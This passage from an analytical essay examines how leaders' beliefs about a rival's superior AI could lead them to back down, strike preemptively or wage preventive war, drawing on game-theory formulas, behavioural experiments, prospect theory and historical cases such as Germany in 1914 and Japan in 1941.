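The rival has a critical risk too. Suppose it has the same payoffs as the leader in the first row, but thinks its AI would halve its losses in a war, from −40 to −20. Its critical risk rises from 0.40 to 20/30, or about 0.67. If the leader's critical risk has fallen to 0.20, the rival is willing to run more than three times as much risk.

Powell analysed a similar situation in 2003, when the United States was planning a national missile defence. He concluded that the defence would make a weaker nuclear state more likely to back down, though the effect would be modest unless the defence was very good. It would also make the United States press its interests harder, which would raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States unless the defence was extremely effective. Even if the Americans judged their defence correctly, they could choose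 to run more risk, because a nuclear attack would do them less harm.

Like missile defences, better AI could make retreat more common and the remaining confrontations more dangerous. The analogy is imperfect, because missile defences directly limit the damage from a nuclear war, while AI advice does so only if it helps the rival win quickly or disarm its opponent.

The comparison of resolve also explains why the clearest cases of backing down may never appear in records of crises. Powell shows that if both governments know which of them is less resolute, that side never escalates. It gives way at once because it would have to do so eventually, and escalating would only add risk. A crisis happens only when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side may think the other will retreat. A leader who is convinced that the rival has better AI, and whose rival knows this, might never contest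 the island. With no crisis to record, historians would undercount the leaders who backed down because of the belief.

The rival may also have less faith in its AI than the leader does. A rival general who knows that the logistics reports are false, or that the software failed in the last exercise, may be just as frightened of war as the leader. A leader who backed down would then hand over the island to a rival who was about to withdraw. This mistake is hard to learn from, because nobody finds out what the rival would have done without the concession.

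### Whether the leader can live with yielding

Retreat looks reasonable in the second row of the table because it brings a loss of only 10. Leaders often expect a much larger loss. Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University (not the Glenn Snyder who wrote with Diesing), studied how President Kennedy reasoned during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy argued that a compromise would lower the risk of war in the short run but raise it in the long run. On this view, standing firm protected both American prestige and peace, so he did not have to choose between them. Snyder's explanation is that when the facts are ambiguous, people who face a painful choice between two things they value tend to persuade themselves that the two go together.

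If Snyder is right, B partly reflects what the leader already wants to do. A leader inclined to fight can decide that the rival will never stop at one island, while a leader inclined to yield can use the estimate on the AI page as an excuse, because nobody can check it. Leaders may therefore settle on the payoffs after making the decision, whereas the formula assumes that the payoffs come first.

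Beliefs about AI can also lower B, the value of backing down, for less psychological reasons. A rival who wins the island learns roughly how much pressure the leader can stand, and can use that next time. If the leader also thinks the rival's AI is improving faster than their own side's, they will expect the next demand to come when resisting is even less attractive. So a leader might concede to a rival whose lead is steady but refuse one whose lead is growing.

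A good settlement makes retreat less damaging for a leader. Khrushchev, who knew that his nuclear forces were weaker, withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962 in return for an American promise not to invade the island. A leader who privately believes that a rival has better AI has a reason to seek such terms early, while the rival is still unsure how far the leader will go.

### People playing against machines

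Nobody can measure a president's critical risk, but experimenters have measured how people behave when they think their opponent is a machine, or a person who may be using one. The most relevant result comes from *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), which used an online research panel to recruit 1,395 people in Britain for an auction that rewards escalation. Two players bid for a prize of 100 points in steps of five. Both pay what they bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. A player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then faces the same choice, and the bids can climb far past the value of the prize.

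Ferraz and Houf varied what people read about their opponent separately from who the opponent really was, without lying to them. When people read nothing about the opponent and faced another person, the median price over 30 rounds was 56.2 points. Reading that the opponent was or might be "an AI trained to play optimally" lowered the median by 8.8 points (8.8 per cent of the prize; 95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 15.8). Reading that it was or might be a human raised the median by 6.7 points. Reading only that it was "an AI" had no detectable effect.

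The kind of bid that changed matters more to the question of backing down. A player can raise after the opponent has overtaken them, or raise again while already ahead. The optimising-machine label reduced the raises people made while ahead by about 0.7 per round, and had no detectable effect on the raises they made when behind. People showed restraint by provoking the supposedly expert machine less, but it would be a stretch to call this backing down, because they answered about as often once it overtook them. Ferraz and Houf describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. They suggest that pushing against an optimal player may look futile, but they can't determine from their data why people held back.

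The restraint was not obviously wise. The AI players never gave up when they were only one step behind, so a person could win a round against them only by raising again while ahead, which the label discouraged.

*Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) tests a setting closer to AI decision support, because people made all the decisions and AI could only advise them. Its main comparison involved about 160 people from the University of Bonn's pool of volunteers, none of whom could use AI. Half read that no one in their group of four could use AI, and half read that some of the others might be using it. Each person then divided 20 tokens between a private account and a shared one, where every token earned 0.4 for each member. The group gains if everyone shares, but each person does better by keeping the tokens.

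People who knew that nobody had AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average, and those who thought others might have it contributed 7.39, which is 22 per cent less. In another game, where everyone's reward depended on the member who worked least, average effort was 18 per cent lower, at 10.4 hours instead of 12.62. Atella-Suri and Kube report differences of 29 and 21 per cent because they divide by the lower figure. The evidence is fairly thin, since the result for contributions has a p-value of 0.042 and they used one-sided tests for the predictions they registered in advance. They had also predicted that effort would rise, because they thought AI would help the others see that everyone gains from working hard.

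Uncertainty may be part of the explanation. When the researchers asked two chatbots how much to contribute, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended nothing in 95 of 100 attempts, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 tokens in 54 of 100. Participants also felt less close to group members who might be using AI.

Giving less to a shared pot is different from backing down in a crisis. The effort game looks more like two armies agreeing to pull back together, each going only as far as it trusts the other to go. If the result carried over, fear of the rival's AI would make that kind of joint retreat harder, even if it made giving up the island unilaterally more attractive. Atella-Suri and Kube also cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2025) in which only one player had a chatbot's help. The overall rate of cooperation did not change significantly, though the players without help saw those with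 it as more competitive.

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested whether people expect language models to reason better than humans. Three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to guess 50 should guess lower, and one who expects them to reason the same way should guess lower still, down to zero, the game's equilibrium. The 72 students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed zero rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent. Everyone played against people first, so practice may explain some of the change. When the researchers left out the one session where the human version came right at the start, the difference in average guesses was no longer significant.

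The students had overestimated the models in the experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both guessed 50. The mistake didn't hurt them, because even a guess of zero beats two guesses of 50. But a leader who overestimates a rival's AI in the same way could lose an island by backing down.

Other experiments found little or no adjustment. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) found that people barely changed their strategies against language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, by Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, people played a competitive game repeatedly against each other or against algorithms. Scores did not differ significantly, although people showed a trend towards more sophisticated learning against the algorithms.

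People can even become more trusting when they face an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. When the players could communicate, people reciprocated a human partner's cooperation but cooperated unconditionally with an AI. That AI nearly always opened by cooperating, so it was a much friendlier opponent than a rival government.

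Avoyan and Dedyukhin (2025) registered a study, *Sentiments Toward AI Assistance*, in December 2025, before there were any results. It comes closer to testing the belief itself. To find out whether people think AI can make a beginner play like an expert, it assigns each of about 400 people to one of four kinds of opponent, which differ in their characteristics and available resources.

### Why the games are weak evidence about leaders

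In Ferraz and Houf's auction, the prize was worth 20 pence, and a player who finished with a negative balance got no bonus, so nobody could lose money. That removes the most important term in the critical risk formula, because the argument for backing down depends on C getting worse, and C in the auction could never fall below zero. It isn't clear which way this distorts the result, since people facing a real disaster might give way sooner, or they might gamble to avoid a loss that already seems certain.

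Heads of government also differ from students and online workers in ways that affect their decisions. They have usually won contests to reach office, they have advisers who argue with them, and they may have studied the rival for years, whereas people in the auction had ten seconds to answer a bid. Conceding to an anonymous stranger has few consequences beyond the game, while a leader who concedes an island may lose an election or be overthrown.

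Experience and intelligence might not make leaders less responsive to the belief. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, the students who understood the game best were more likely than the others to guess zero against the machines, though only a dozen students met the researchers' standard for that group. A shrewd leader may take a report of superior AI more seriously than an average student would, because the leader can see more ways the rival could use it.

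Ferraz and Houf's participants did not react detectably to the plain label "an AI", but they did react when the label described a machine that was good at beating them. This is perhaps the most useful result for anyone writing a leader's briefing, because by 2026 most governments know that their rivals' armed forces use AI.

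## When the belief leads a leader to strike early

Believing that a rival has better AI could persuade one leader to give up the island and another to attack first. A leader who thinks the rival is about to attack may strike before it does, which strategists call preemption. A leader who expects no attack soon may still start a preventive war, thinking the rival's AI is improving so quickly that fighting in five years would go much worse than fighting today. Karl Mueller of RAND notes that international law may allow preemption but usually forbids preventive war. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

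### Fear of an imminent attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave, and the homeowner would rather let him go. But either may fire because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Schelling calls this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

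For the leader with the AI page, let peace be worth 0, let F be the result of striking first and let S be the result of absorbing the rival's strike. F and S are both negative, and S is usually worse. If the leader thinks there is a chance q that the rival will attack, waiting is worth qS on average, so striking is better when F is greater than qS. Because S is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

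q > F / S

The right-hand side is the threshold, the chance of attack above which striking first makes sense.

| What the leader believes | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides' AI is about equal | −50 | −100 | 0.50 |
| The rival's AI can find and destroy the retaliatory force | −50 | −200 | 0.25 |
| It can do that and also blunt the leader's own first strike | −150 | −200 | 0.75 |

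Suppose the leader puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent. With equal AI, the average loss is 30 from waiting and 50 from striking, so the leader waits. If the rival's AI can find the country's submarines and mobile launchers, the loss from waiting rises to 60 and the leader should strike. If the AI would also detect the strike in advance and move the rival's forces out of the way, the loss from striking rises to 150 and the leader should wait.

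A leader's threshold for striking first depends on how bad striking first would be relative to being struck first. If the leader thinks the rival's AI makes both outcomes twice as bad, the threshold stays the same. The belief therefore encourages a first strike only if the leader thinks the AI is better at attacking the leader's forces than at protecting the rival's. There is no obvious reason to think so, since software that can find the leader's submarines should also detect the leader's crews preparing missiles for launch. But a frightened leader may think mostly about the threat to their own forces.

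The belief also raises q. A rival that could destroy most of the leader's retaliatory force has less to fear from starting a war. If its F is −20 and its S is −100, it will strike once it puts the chance of attack above 20 per cent, and a leader who works this out should expect an attack sooner. Suppose the leader, whose threshold is 25 per cent, starts with q at 20 per cent and sends mobile launchers out of their bases as a precaution. The rival's AI detects the move within minutes, and the rival puts its bombers on alert, which raises q to 30 per cent. Neither government wanted a war, but the leader now has a reason to strike, which would not be the case if the threshold were 50 per cent.

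Advanced AI might instead restrain leaders, according to Stanford political scientist James Fearon. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that better hacking should make commanders less confident that any complicated operation will work, because they can't tell whether the enemy is already inside their systems. He thinks this worry could be a mild force for peace if both sides have it. But if only one side's AI could find every intrusion and also disable the enemy's command systems, that side could gain a large advantage in conventional fighting, at least for a while.

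### Confidence in the second strike

A leader worries less about a disarming attack when the country's second-strike capability seems secure. A rival that expects retaliation has little reason to attack, so q, the leader's estimate of the probability of an attack, is low. If the rival can retaliate too, striking first (F) is nearly as bad as being struck first (S). With F at −190, S at −200 and peace at 0, the leader would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking.

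In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz treats a state's confidence that it could retaliate as the main condition. He thinks more confident states are less likely to put AI into their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. He suggests that this may be one reason senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about the idea, and that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting. His prediction is about how states run their nuclear forces, and he says the evidence to test it does not exist yet.

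The same condition should apply when leaders believe that a rival has better AI. An American president could see the rival's lead as bad news for Taiwan, while a North Korean leader could see it as a threat to the country's whole nuclear deterrent. Chinese leaders, whose military researchers fear that American AI could find their missiles, are probably somewhere in between.

Fearon thinks a state with well-prepared nuclear forces can stay confident even against very advanced AI. Horowitz's doubts about hitting every launcher at once also apply to submarines and hidden warheads, and Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack. If an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 targets, it destroys all of them only about 5 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per target, the figure rises to 74 per cent. The attacker cannot learn which of these figures is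 right before trying.

The defender can also make the problem harder, for example by adding decoys. Fearon repeats a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them. Fearon guesses that a leader who came to believe a first strike would work better would probably not plan one in cold blood. He thinks the more likely danger is reciprocal fear in an intense crisis or the first days of a war.

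Fearon's argument should calm a leader who expects the rival's generals to reason as he does, but they may not. Horowitz warns that militaries may overrate AI surveillance while the technology is new, and so take more risks in a crisis. A leader who doubts that the rival's AI can find the submarines could still fear an attack by people who believe it can. In their *Introduction* to the journal issue containing Horowitz's article, Trinkunas and Lin add that the attacker might not need nuclear weapons. It could attack nuclear forces with drones and precise conventional missiles, expecting the victim to hesitate to respond with a nuclear strike.

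Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, warns that a state that believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Leaders seem to have usually resisted it in the past. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter classed only three of the 67 wars between states since 1816 as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Soviet leaders who feared a surprise American attack in the early 1980s did not strike either. However, most governments in Reiter's period never had to worry that software could find all their weapons, so his figures are better evidence of leaders' general caution than of how they would react to AI.

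### Fear of being weaker later

Fearon set out the logic of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In a simplified version, the island is worth 1 to each side. The leader would win a war today with probability p₁, and a war in a few years, after the rival's AI has improved, with probability p₂. The leader's losses from fighting are a and the rival's are b, measured as shares of the island's value.

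Fighting now is worth p₁ − a on average. If the leader waits, the rival will demand a settlement that reflects its new strength. The largest share it will let the leader keep is p₂ + b, because it would do better by fighting than by conceding more. The leader therefore prefers war now to any settlement available later if p₁ − a is greater than p₂ + b, which means

p₁ − p₂ > a + b

An early strike makes sense only if the leader expects their chance of winning to fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. The rival could promise to keep to today's terms, but nothing would force it to do so once it was stronger, which is why Powell calls this a commitment problem. The condition leaves out what the leader gains from holding the island in the meantime, so it slightly exaggerates the case for war.

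Suppose first that neither country has nuclear weapons. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but expects only a 35 per cent chance once the rival's AI matures. If war would cost the leader 10 per cent of the island's value and the rival 8 per cent, the 25-point fall exceeds the combined cost of 18 points, so the leader should attack. If the leader expects the chance to fall only to 45 per cent, waiting is better.

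A leader who thinks the rival is already far ahead has less reason for preventive war, because a 15 per cent chance of winning today can't fall by 18 points. Preventive war is most tempting to a leader who is roughly level with the rival and expects to fall behind. The page in the briefing would therefore have to contain a forecast of that decline to create this motive. If it reported that the rival's AI is much better today and will keep the same lead, the leader would have no preventive reason to fight.

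Now suppose both countries have nuclear weapons, a nuclear exchange would cost each side 20 times what the island is worth, and the war has a 5 per cent chance of leading to one. This adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 to each side's costs, raising the combined cost from 0.18 to 2.18. The chance of winning can't fall by more than 1, so preventive war makes no sense however good the rival's AI becomes. The original 25-point fall would justify war only if the chance of a nuclear exchange were below 0.07/40, or about 1 in 570.

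The answer changes if the leader thinks that more than an island is at stake. Suppose the leader expects the rival's AI to let it dictate to the whole country one day, and values the country's independence at 50 islands. Each side's loss in a nuclear exchange is then only 0.4 of the stake, and the leader would accept a nuclear risk of up to about 31 per cent for the same 25-point fall. Nothing about the weapons is different. The leader simply believes something more dramatic about AI. (The rival would probably also fight harder over so large a stake, which would make a nuclear exchange more likely.)

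In his 2025 chapter, Fearon uses Schelling's logic of risk-taking to argue that the dramatic belief is mistaken. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is still very dangerous to invade. If Fearon is right, better AI won't enable a rival to dictate to a nuclear-armed country, so the 50-island stake is imaginary. He accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. An island is marginal territory, so the leader may be right to expect to do worse there. But few leaders could be confident that the nuclear risk of a war over it was below 1 in 570.

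### Germany in 1914

Germany before the First World War is the best-known case of a government that feared a rival's growth and then went to war, though historians still argue about how much that fear explains the war. Russia's army programme was due to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime strength by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways to bring Russian troops to the German border faster. Germany planned to beat France before Russia finished mobilising, so faster Russian railways threatened the whole plan.

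Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German Foreign Office, later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. Jagow wrote that he refused. Later in the war, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, privately admitted that it had in a certain sense been a preventive war.

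Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that Germany's leaders deliberately chose a major war because they expected Russia to overtake them. Fritz Fischer, whose books started the modern dispute in the 1960s, argued that German leaders wanted to make their country a world power and that Russia's growth mainly affected the timing. In Konrad Jarausch's account, Bethmann Hollweg gambled that Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia without Russian intervention, and accepted the risk of a larger war. If Jarausch is right, fear of decline led Germany to take more risk in a crisis that somebody else had started. This is a weaker claim than Copeland's, and a more plausible model of how a page about AI might affect a leader.

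In *Better Now Than Later* (2014), Jack Snyder notes that all the continental great powers thought it was better to fight in 1914 than later, even though power cannot shift against everyone at once. He thinks this was partly because power has many dimensions and leaders are bad at adding them up. He also thinks governments became trapped when they tried to stop unfavourable shifts by threatening their rivals. Leaders could similarly misjudge the overall balance in AI. An American president who looks at how quickly China builds things and a Chinese president who looks at American models could each conclude that the other side is pulling ahead.

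Fear of imminent attack also affected events once the crisis began. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, and each day of mobilisation made Germany's war plan less likely to work. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. It is hard to say how much of that decision came from fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 and how much from fear of what it could do within the next week.

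German officers could at least count Russian battalions and railway lines, but they may still have overestimated Russia, which lost heavily at Tannenberg in August 1914 and collapsed into revolution in 1917, the year its army programme was due to finish. The war helped cause that collapse, so nobody knows how strong Russia would have been if peace had lasted. A forecast of how good a rival's AI will be in three years must be less reliable than Moltke's forecast of Russian strength.

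### Attacking the rival's AI

If a leader fears a rival's AI, they could attack it instead of the rival's army. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states should answer any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers how the United States should respond to human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The suggestion that drew most attention, recorded in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), was to bomb Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first.

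*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then makes the game more realistic by adding repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes competition fiercer. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as AI that escapes its makers' control. These results assume that leaders see the payoffs as Root does, which is disputed.

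Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs matter more here than the state of the technology. He thinks desperation can push states into disastrous wars, as it did Japan in 1941, and that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel similarly desperate. A state that is losing the race might also attack its rival's AI industry and accept retaliation in kind, because it would be giving up a weaker industry to cripple a stronger one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

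In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) draws out an implication of another RAND study, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If war becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, explaining the technology to them could be dangerous, and so could leaving them ignorant of it. Mueller advises the country in the lead to avoid exaggerating what its AI will do, but he admits that the American government can't do much about this, because companies that want investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

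There are good reasons to doubt that governments would carry out such attacks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

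The closest precedent is probably the Chinese nuclear programme. The Kennedy administration considered attacking it and sounded out the Soviet Union about the idea. American leaders expected a large shift in power that would be hard to reverse, and China could not yet answer with a nuclear weapon. They still decided against striking, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. For leaders to strike a rival's AI programme, they would have to fear it more than American leaders feared the Chinese bomb, or think it easier to stop.

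In a crisis, a leader would have a smaller and more tempting target, the software that advises the rival's headquarters. A cyberattack that shut it down for a week might remove the rival's advantage without killing anyone. But the rival may run its nuclear and conventional forces through the same networks. Trinkunas and Lin warn that a government could mistake an attack on such a shared system for an attempt to disarm it. In that case, a leader who wanted only to disable the software would have made the rival think an imminent nuclear attack was more likely, perhaps likely enough for the rival to strike first.

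### Why waiting may be safer

The case for preventive war depends on the rival's advantage lasting. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, with no lead lasting long enough to reshape the world. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. A leader who expects to catch up within two years shouldn't enter the 35 per cent chance for the worst year in the formula, because the rival can't keep a settlement that depends on a temporary advantage.

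A short lead reassures the country that is behind but may tempt the country that is ahead. If the rival expects to lose its lead in two years, it has its own preventive reason to press its demands, or even attack, before then. The leader of the weaker country may see this and raise their estimate of q. A short lead could therefore make the weaker side less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to fear an imminent attack.

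Vaynman and Volpe also think that uncertainty about the size of a lead discourages drastic action. For example, if the leader sees only a 30 per cent chance that the rival's AI will cut the odds of victory by 25 points, the expected fall is 7.5 points, well below the combined cost of 18. Sarah Kreps, the collection's first author, considers prolonged uncertainty the main danger because it leads governments to miscalculate. Both views can be right, because uncertainty weakens the reason to start a war deliberately but also lets both governments overrate their chances and refuse to compromise over the island.

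The most practical response is to make a strike useless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win the AGI race or slow it down. Their proposal is inspired by the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack helped stabilise the rivalry by removing much of the reason to launch one.

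In the preemption example, if the rival's AI can no longer find the retaliatory force, S moves from −200 back to −100 and the threshold rises from 25 to 50 per cent. Resilience also doesn't require either side to trust the other. Spare data centres, and staff who can plan operations when the software fails, do not make the rival more vulnerable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of threats to attack AI projects. By contrast, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the sabotage proposal, arguing that the race to superintelligence gives states reasons for conflict whether or not anyone adopts the proposal.

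Mueller described the limits of resilience before the Rideout strategy appeared. A country must pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for what is still unprotected. Resilience also deters only attacks that cost the attacker something. If hacking a rival's data centre costs 1 and success is worth 100, even a 5 per cent chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, provided the attacker expects to stay hidden. Ways to counter a rival's military AI are harder to develop without alarming anyone, because a country that learns to blind the rival's software to defend itself also makes its own first strike more likely to succeed.

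## Taking risks to avoid a loss: prospect theory

The arguments for giving up the island and for attacking early both assume that a leader multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the better average. People often depart from this rule in predictable ways, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979 in their prospect theory. Its best-known finding is that people will gamble to avoid a loss when they would refuse a similar gamble over a gain. A leader who thinks a rival has better AI may well feel that the country has already lost something.

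### How the theory works

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. This is usually their present situation, but it can also be what they used to have or what they hoped for. For example, a country that comes out of a crisis with half an island has gained if it started with none of it and lost if it started with all of it.

People give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which Kahneman and Tversky call loss aversion. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which revised the theory, reports an experiment in which 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student would accept a 50 percent chance of losing $100 only if the other 50 percent was a chance of winning at least $202.

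People are also less sensitive to each further dollar the further they are from the reference point. The step from losing nothing to losing 50 feels bigger than the step from losing 50 to losing 100, so somebody who must lose 50 anyway has less reason to fear the next 50. Tversky and Kahneman combined loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity in a value function, with these median parameters:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

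v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity, and the 2.25 makes losses loom larger.

The last part of the theory concerns probabilities, which people don't take at face value. They give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. The 1992 weighting function is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where the median c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If c were 1, people would use the true probability. At 0.69, a 5 per cent chance of a loss counts as about 11 per cent, a 60 per cent chance as 52 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 77 per cent.

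Together the two functions imply that people take risks when a loss is likely and avoid them when a gain is likely. The pattern reverses when the probabilities are small, which helps explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and fire insurance. The whole pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

### The gamble over the island

Suppose a leader who backs down is certain to lose 50. Standing firm carries a 60 per cent chance of a lost war, which means a loss of 100, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival gives way and the leader loses nothing. The average loss from standing firm is 60, so a leader who compares average losses backs down.

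With the 1992 parameters, the leader stands firm. Backing down means losing 50, which has a felt value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. Losing 100 has a felt value of about −129, which is less than twice as bad, and its 60 per cent chance is weighted as only 52 per cent. Standing firm therefore has a value of about −67, slightly better than −70. The leader switches to backing down when the chance of losing the war reaches about 64 per cent. At 80 per cent, the value of standing firm falls to about −87.

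Now suppose the leader already thinks of the island as lost, perhaps because the rival's ships have controlled the waters around it for years. Formally giving it up then feels like no loss. Standing firm becomes a 40 per cent chance of gaining 50 and a 60 per cent chance of losing another 50, which has a felt value of about −25. The leader therefore gives up the island, although the possible outcomes are the same as before.

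| How the leader counts | Backing down | Standing firm (60% chance of losing) | Stands firm if the chance of losing is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| By averages | −50 | −60 | 50% |
| 1992 parameters, island still ours | −70 | −67 | 64% |
| 1992 parameters, island already gone | 0 | −25 | 21% |

The reference point therefore matters far more here than the difference between prospect theory and simple averages.

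### What the AI page changes

Believing that the rival has better AI should raise the leader's estimate of the chance of losing, which always counts against standing firm. If the estimate rises from 45 to 60 per cent, a leader who goes by averages switches from standing firm to backing down. A leader who follows prospect theory's 1992 parameters and still counts the island as the country's own stands firm at both estimates. At 80 per cent, both leaders back down. As long as the reference point stays the same, prospect theory makes a leader slower to back down after bad news about the rival's AI than one who goes by averages, but the news never makes the leader bolder.

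Learning that a rival has better AI can make a leader bolder if it makes the present feel like a loss. Suppose a leader thinks the two countries are level, and an admiral proposes seizing a reef near the island. The plan has a 40 per cent chance of improving the country's position by 50 and a 60 per cent chance of worsening it by 50. Its felt value under prospect theory is −25, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so the leader refuses. Then the leader learns that the rival has better AI and feels that the country has fallen to 50 below level. Doing nothing now has a felt value of −70, while the plan, which offers a 40 per cent chance of getting back to level, has a felt value of −67. The leader approves the plan, although it is no better than before. But if the leader also comes to believe that the rival's AI would spot the ships, and this raises the chance of failure to 80 per cent, the leader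 refuses again.

Prospect theory alone doesn't predict whether believing that a rival has better AI makes a leader take more risk or less. That depends on how much the belief raises the leader's estimate of the chance of losing, and on whether the leader sees the AI gap as a recent loss or as the normal state of affairs. Jack Levy, a political scientist who helped bring prospect theory into the study of war, argued in 1992 that people get used to gains faster than they get used to losses. If he is right, a rival that pulls ahead soon sees its lead as something it already owns, while the leader who has fallen behind still compares the present with the time when the two were level. Both then believe they are defending what they already have, and both take more risk than the expected outcomes justify.

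Hopes can serve as reference points too. An American president who expects the United States to lead in AI could feel a tie with China as a loss. North Korea has never led in AI, so its leader might feel no loss on learning that America is far ahead. Prospect theory would then predict more risk-taking from the American president, which is nearly the reverse of Horowitz's argument about second-strike capability, in which North Korea is more likely than the United States to do something dangerous with AI. The predictions differ because a government can fear for its ability to retaliate without feeling that it has lost anything, while one that feels it has lost its lead may still be sure it could retaliate.

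Prospect theory also gives a reason for caution when the danger is a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose standing firm carries a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange, with a loss of 800, and no loss otherwise. The average loss is 40, less than the 50 from giving up the island. But the leader weights the 5 per cent chance as if it were 11 per cent, which gives standing firm a felt value of about −90. That is worse than giving up the island, so the leader backs down. If a rival's better AI makes a nuclear exchange seem possible for the first time, it could affect the leader's choice more than the change in probability suggests. The formula is unreliable for still smaller chances, which Tversky and Kahneman say people may greatly overweight or ignore.

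### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States is hard for any account of risk-taking to explain, because its leaders knew how much stronger their opponent was. Japan had been fighting in China for four years when the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off its oil in the summer of 1941. On 26 November the United States answered Japan's last proposals with the Hull Note, which demanded that Japanese troops leave China and Indochina. Japan's leaders decided on war on 1 December.

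*プロスペクト理論からみた対米開戦* ("The war with America seen through prospect theory"; Kobayashi, 2025), an article in a Japanese naval staff college journal, treats the army as the real decision-maker and reduces its choice to two options, full withdrawal from China or war with the United States. In its account, a rational army would have withdrawn, because the war would be long, Japan could not force the United States to surrender, and the fighting in China had already stretched Japan's economy. Defeat would cost Japan its position in China anyway, and much more.

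The army did not see withdrawal as the less damaging option. Its officers had wanted Manchuria for its resources and as a barrier against the Soviet Union. When Manchuria supplied less than they had hoped, they pushed further into China. The army grew from 17 divisions before the war in China to 49 by the end of 1940, and military spending rose from 10.9 per cent of government expenditure in 1936 to 39.5 per cent in 1940. On 5 November 1941 the prime minister, General Tojo Hideki, told a conference before the emperor that Japan had sent a million men, suffered heavy casualties and spent tens of billions of yen in China, and that all this had to produce results. According to Kobayashi, many officers would also have found withdrawal humiliating because it meant returning to an international order run by Britain and America.

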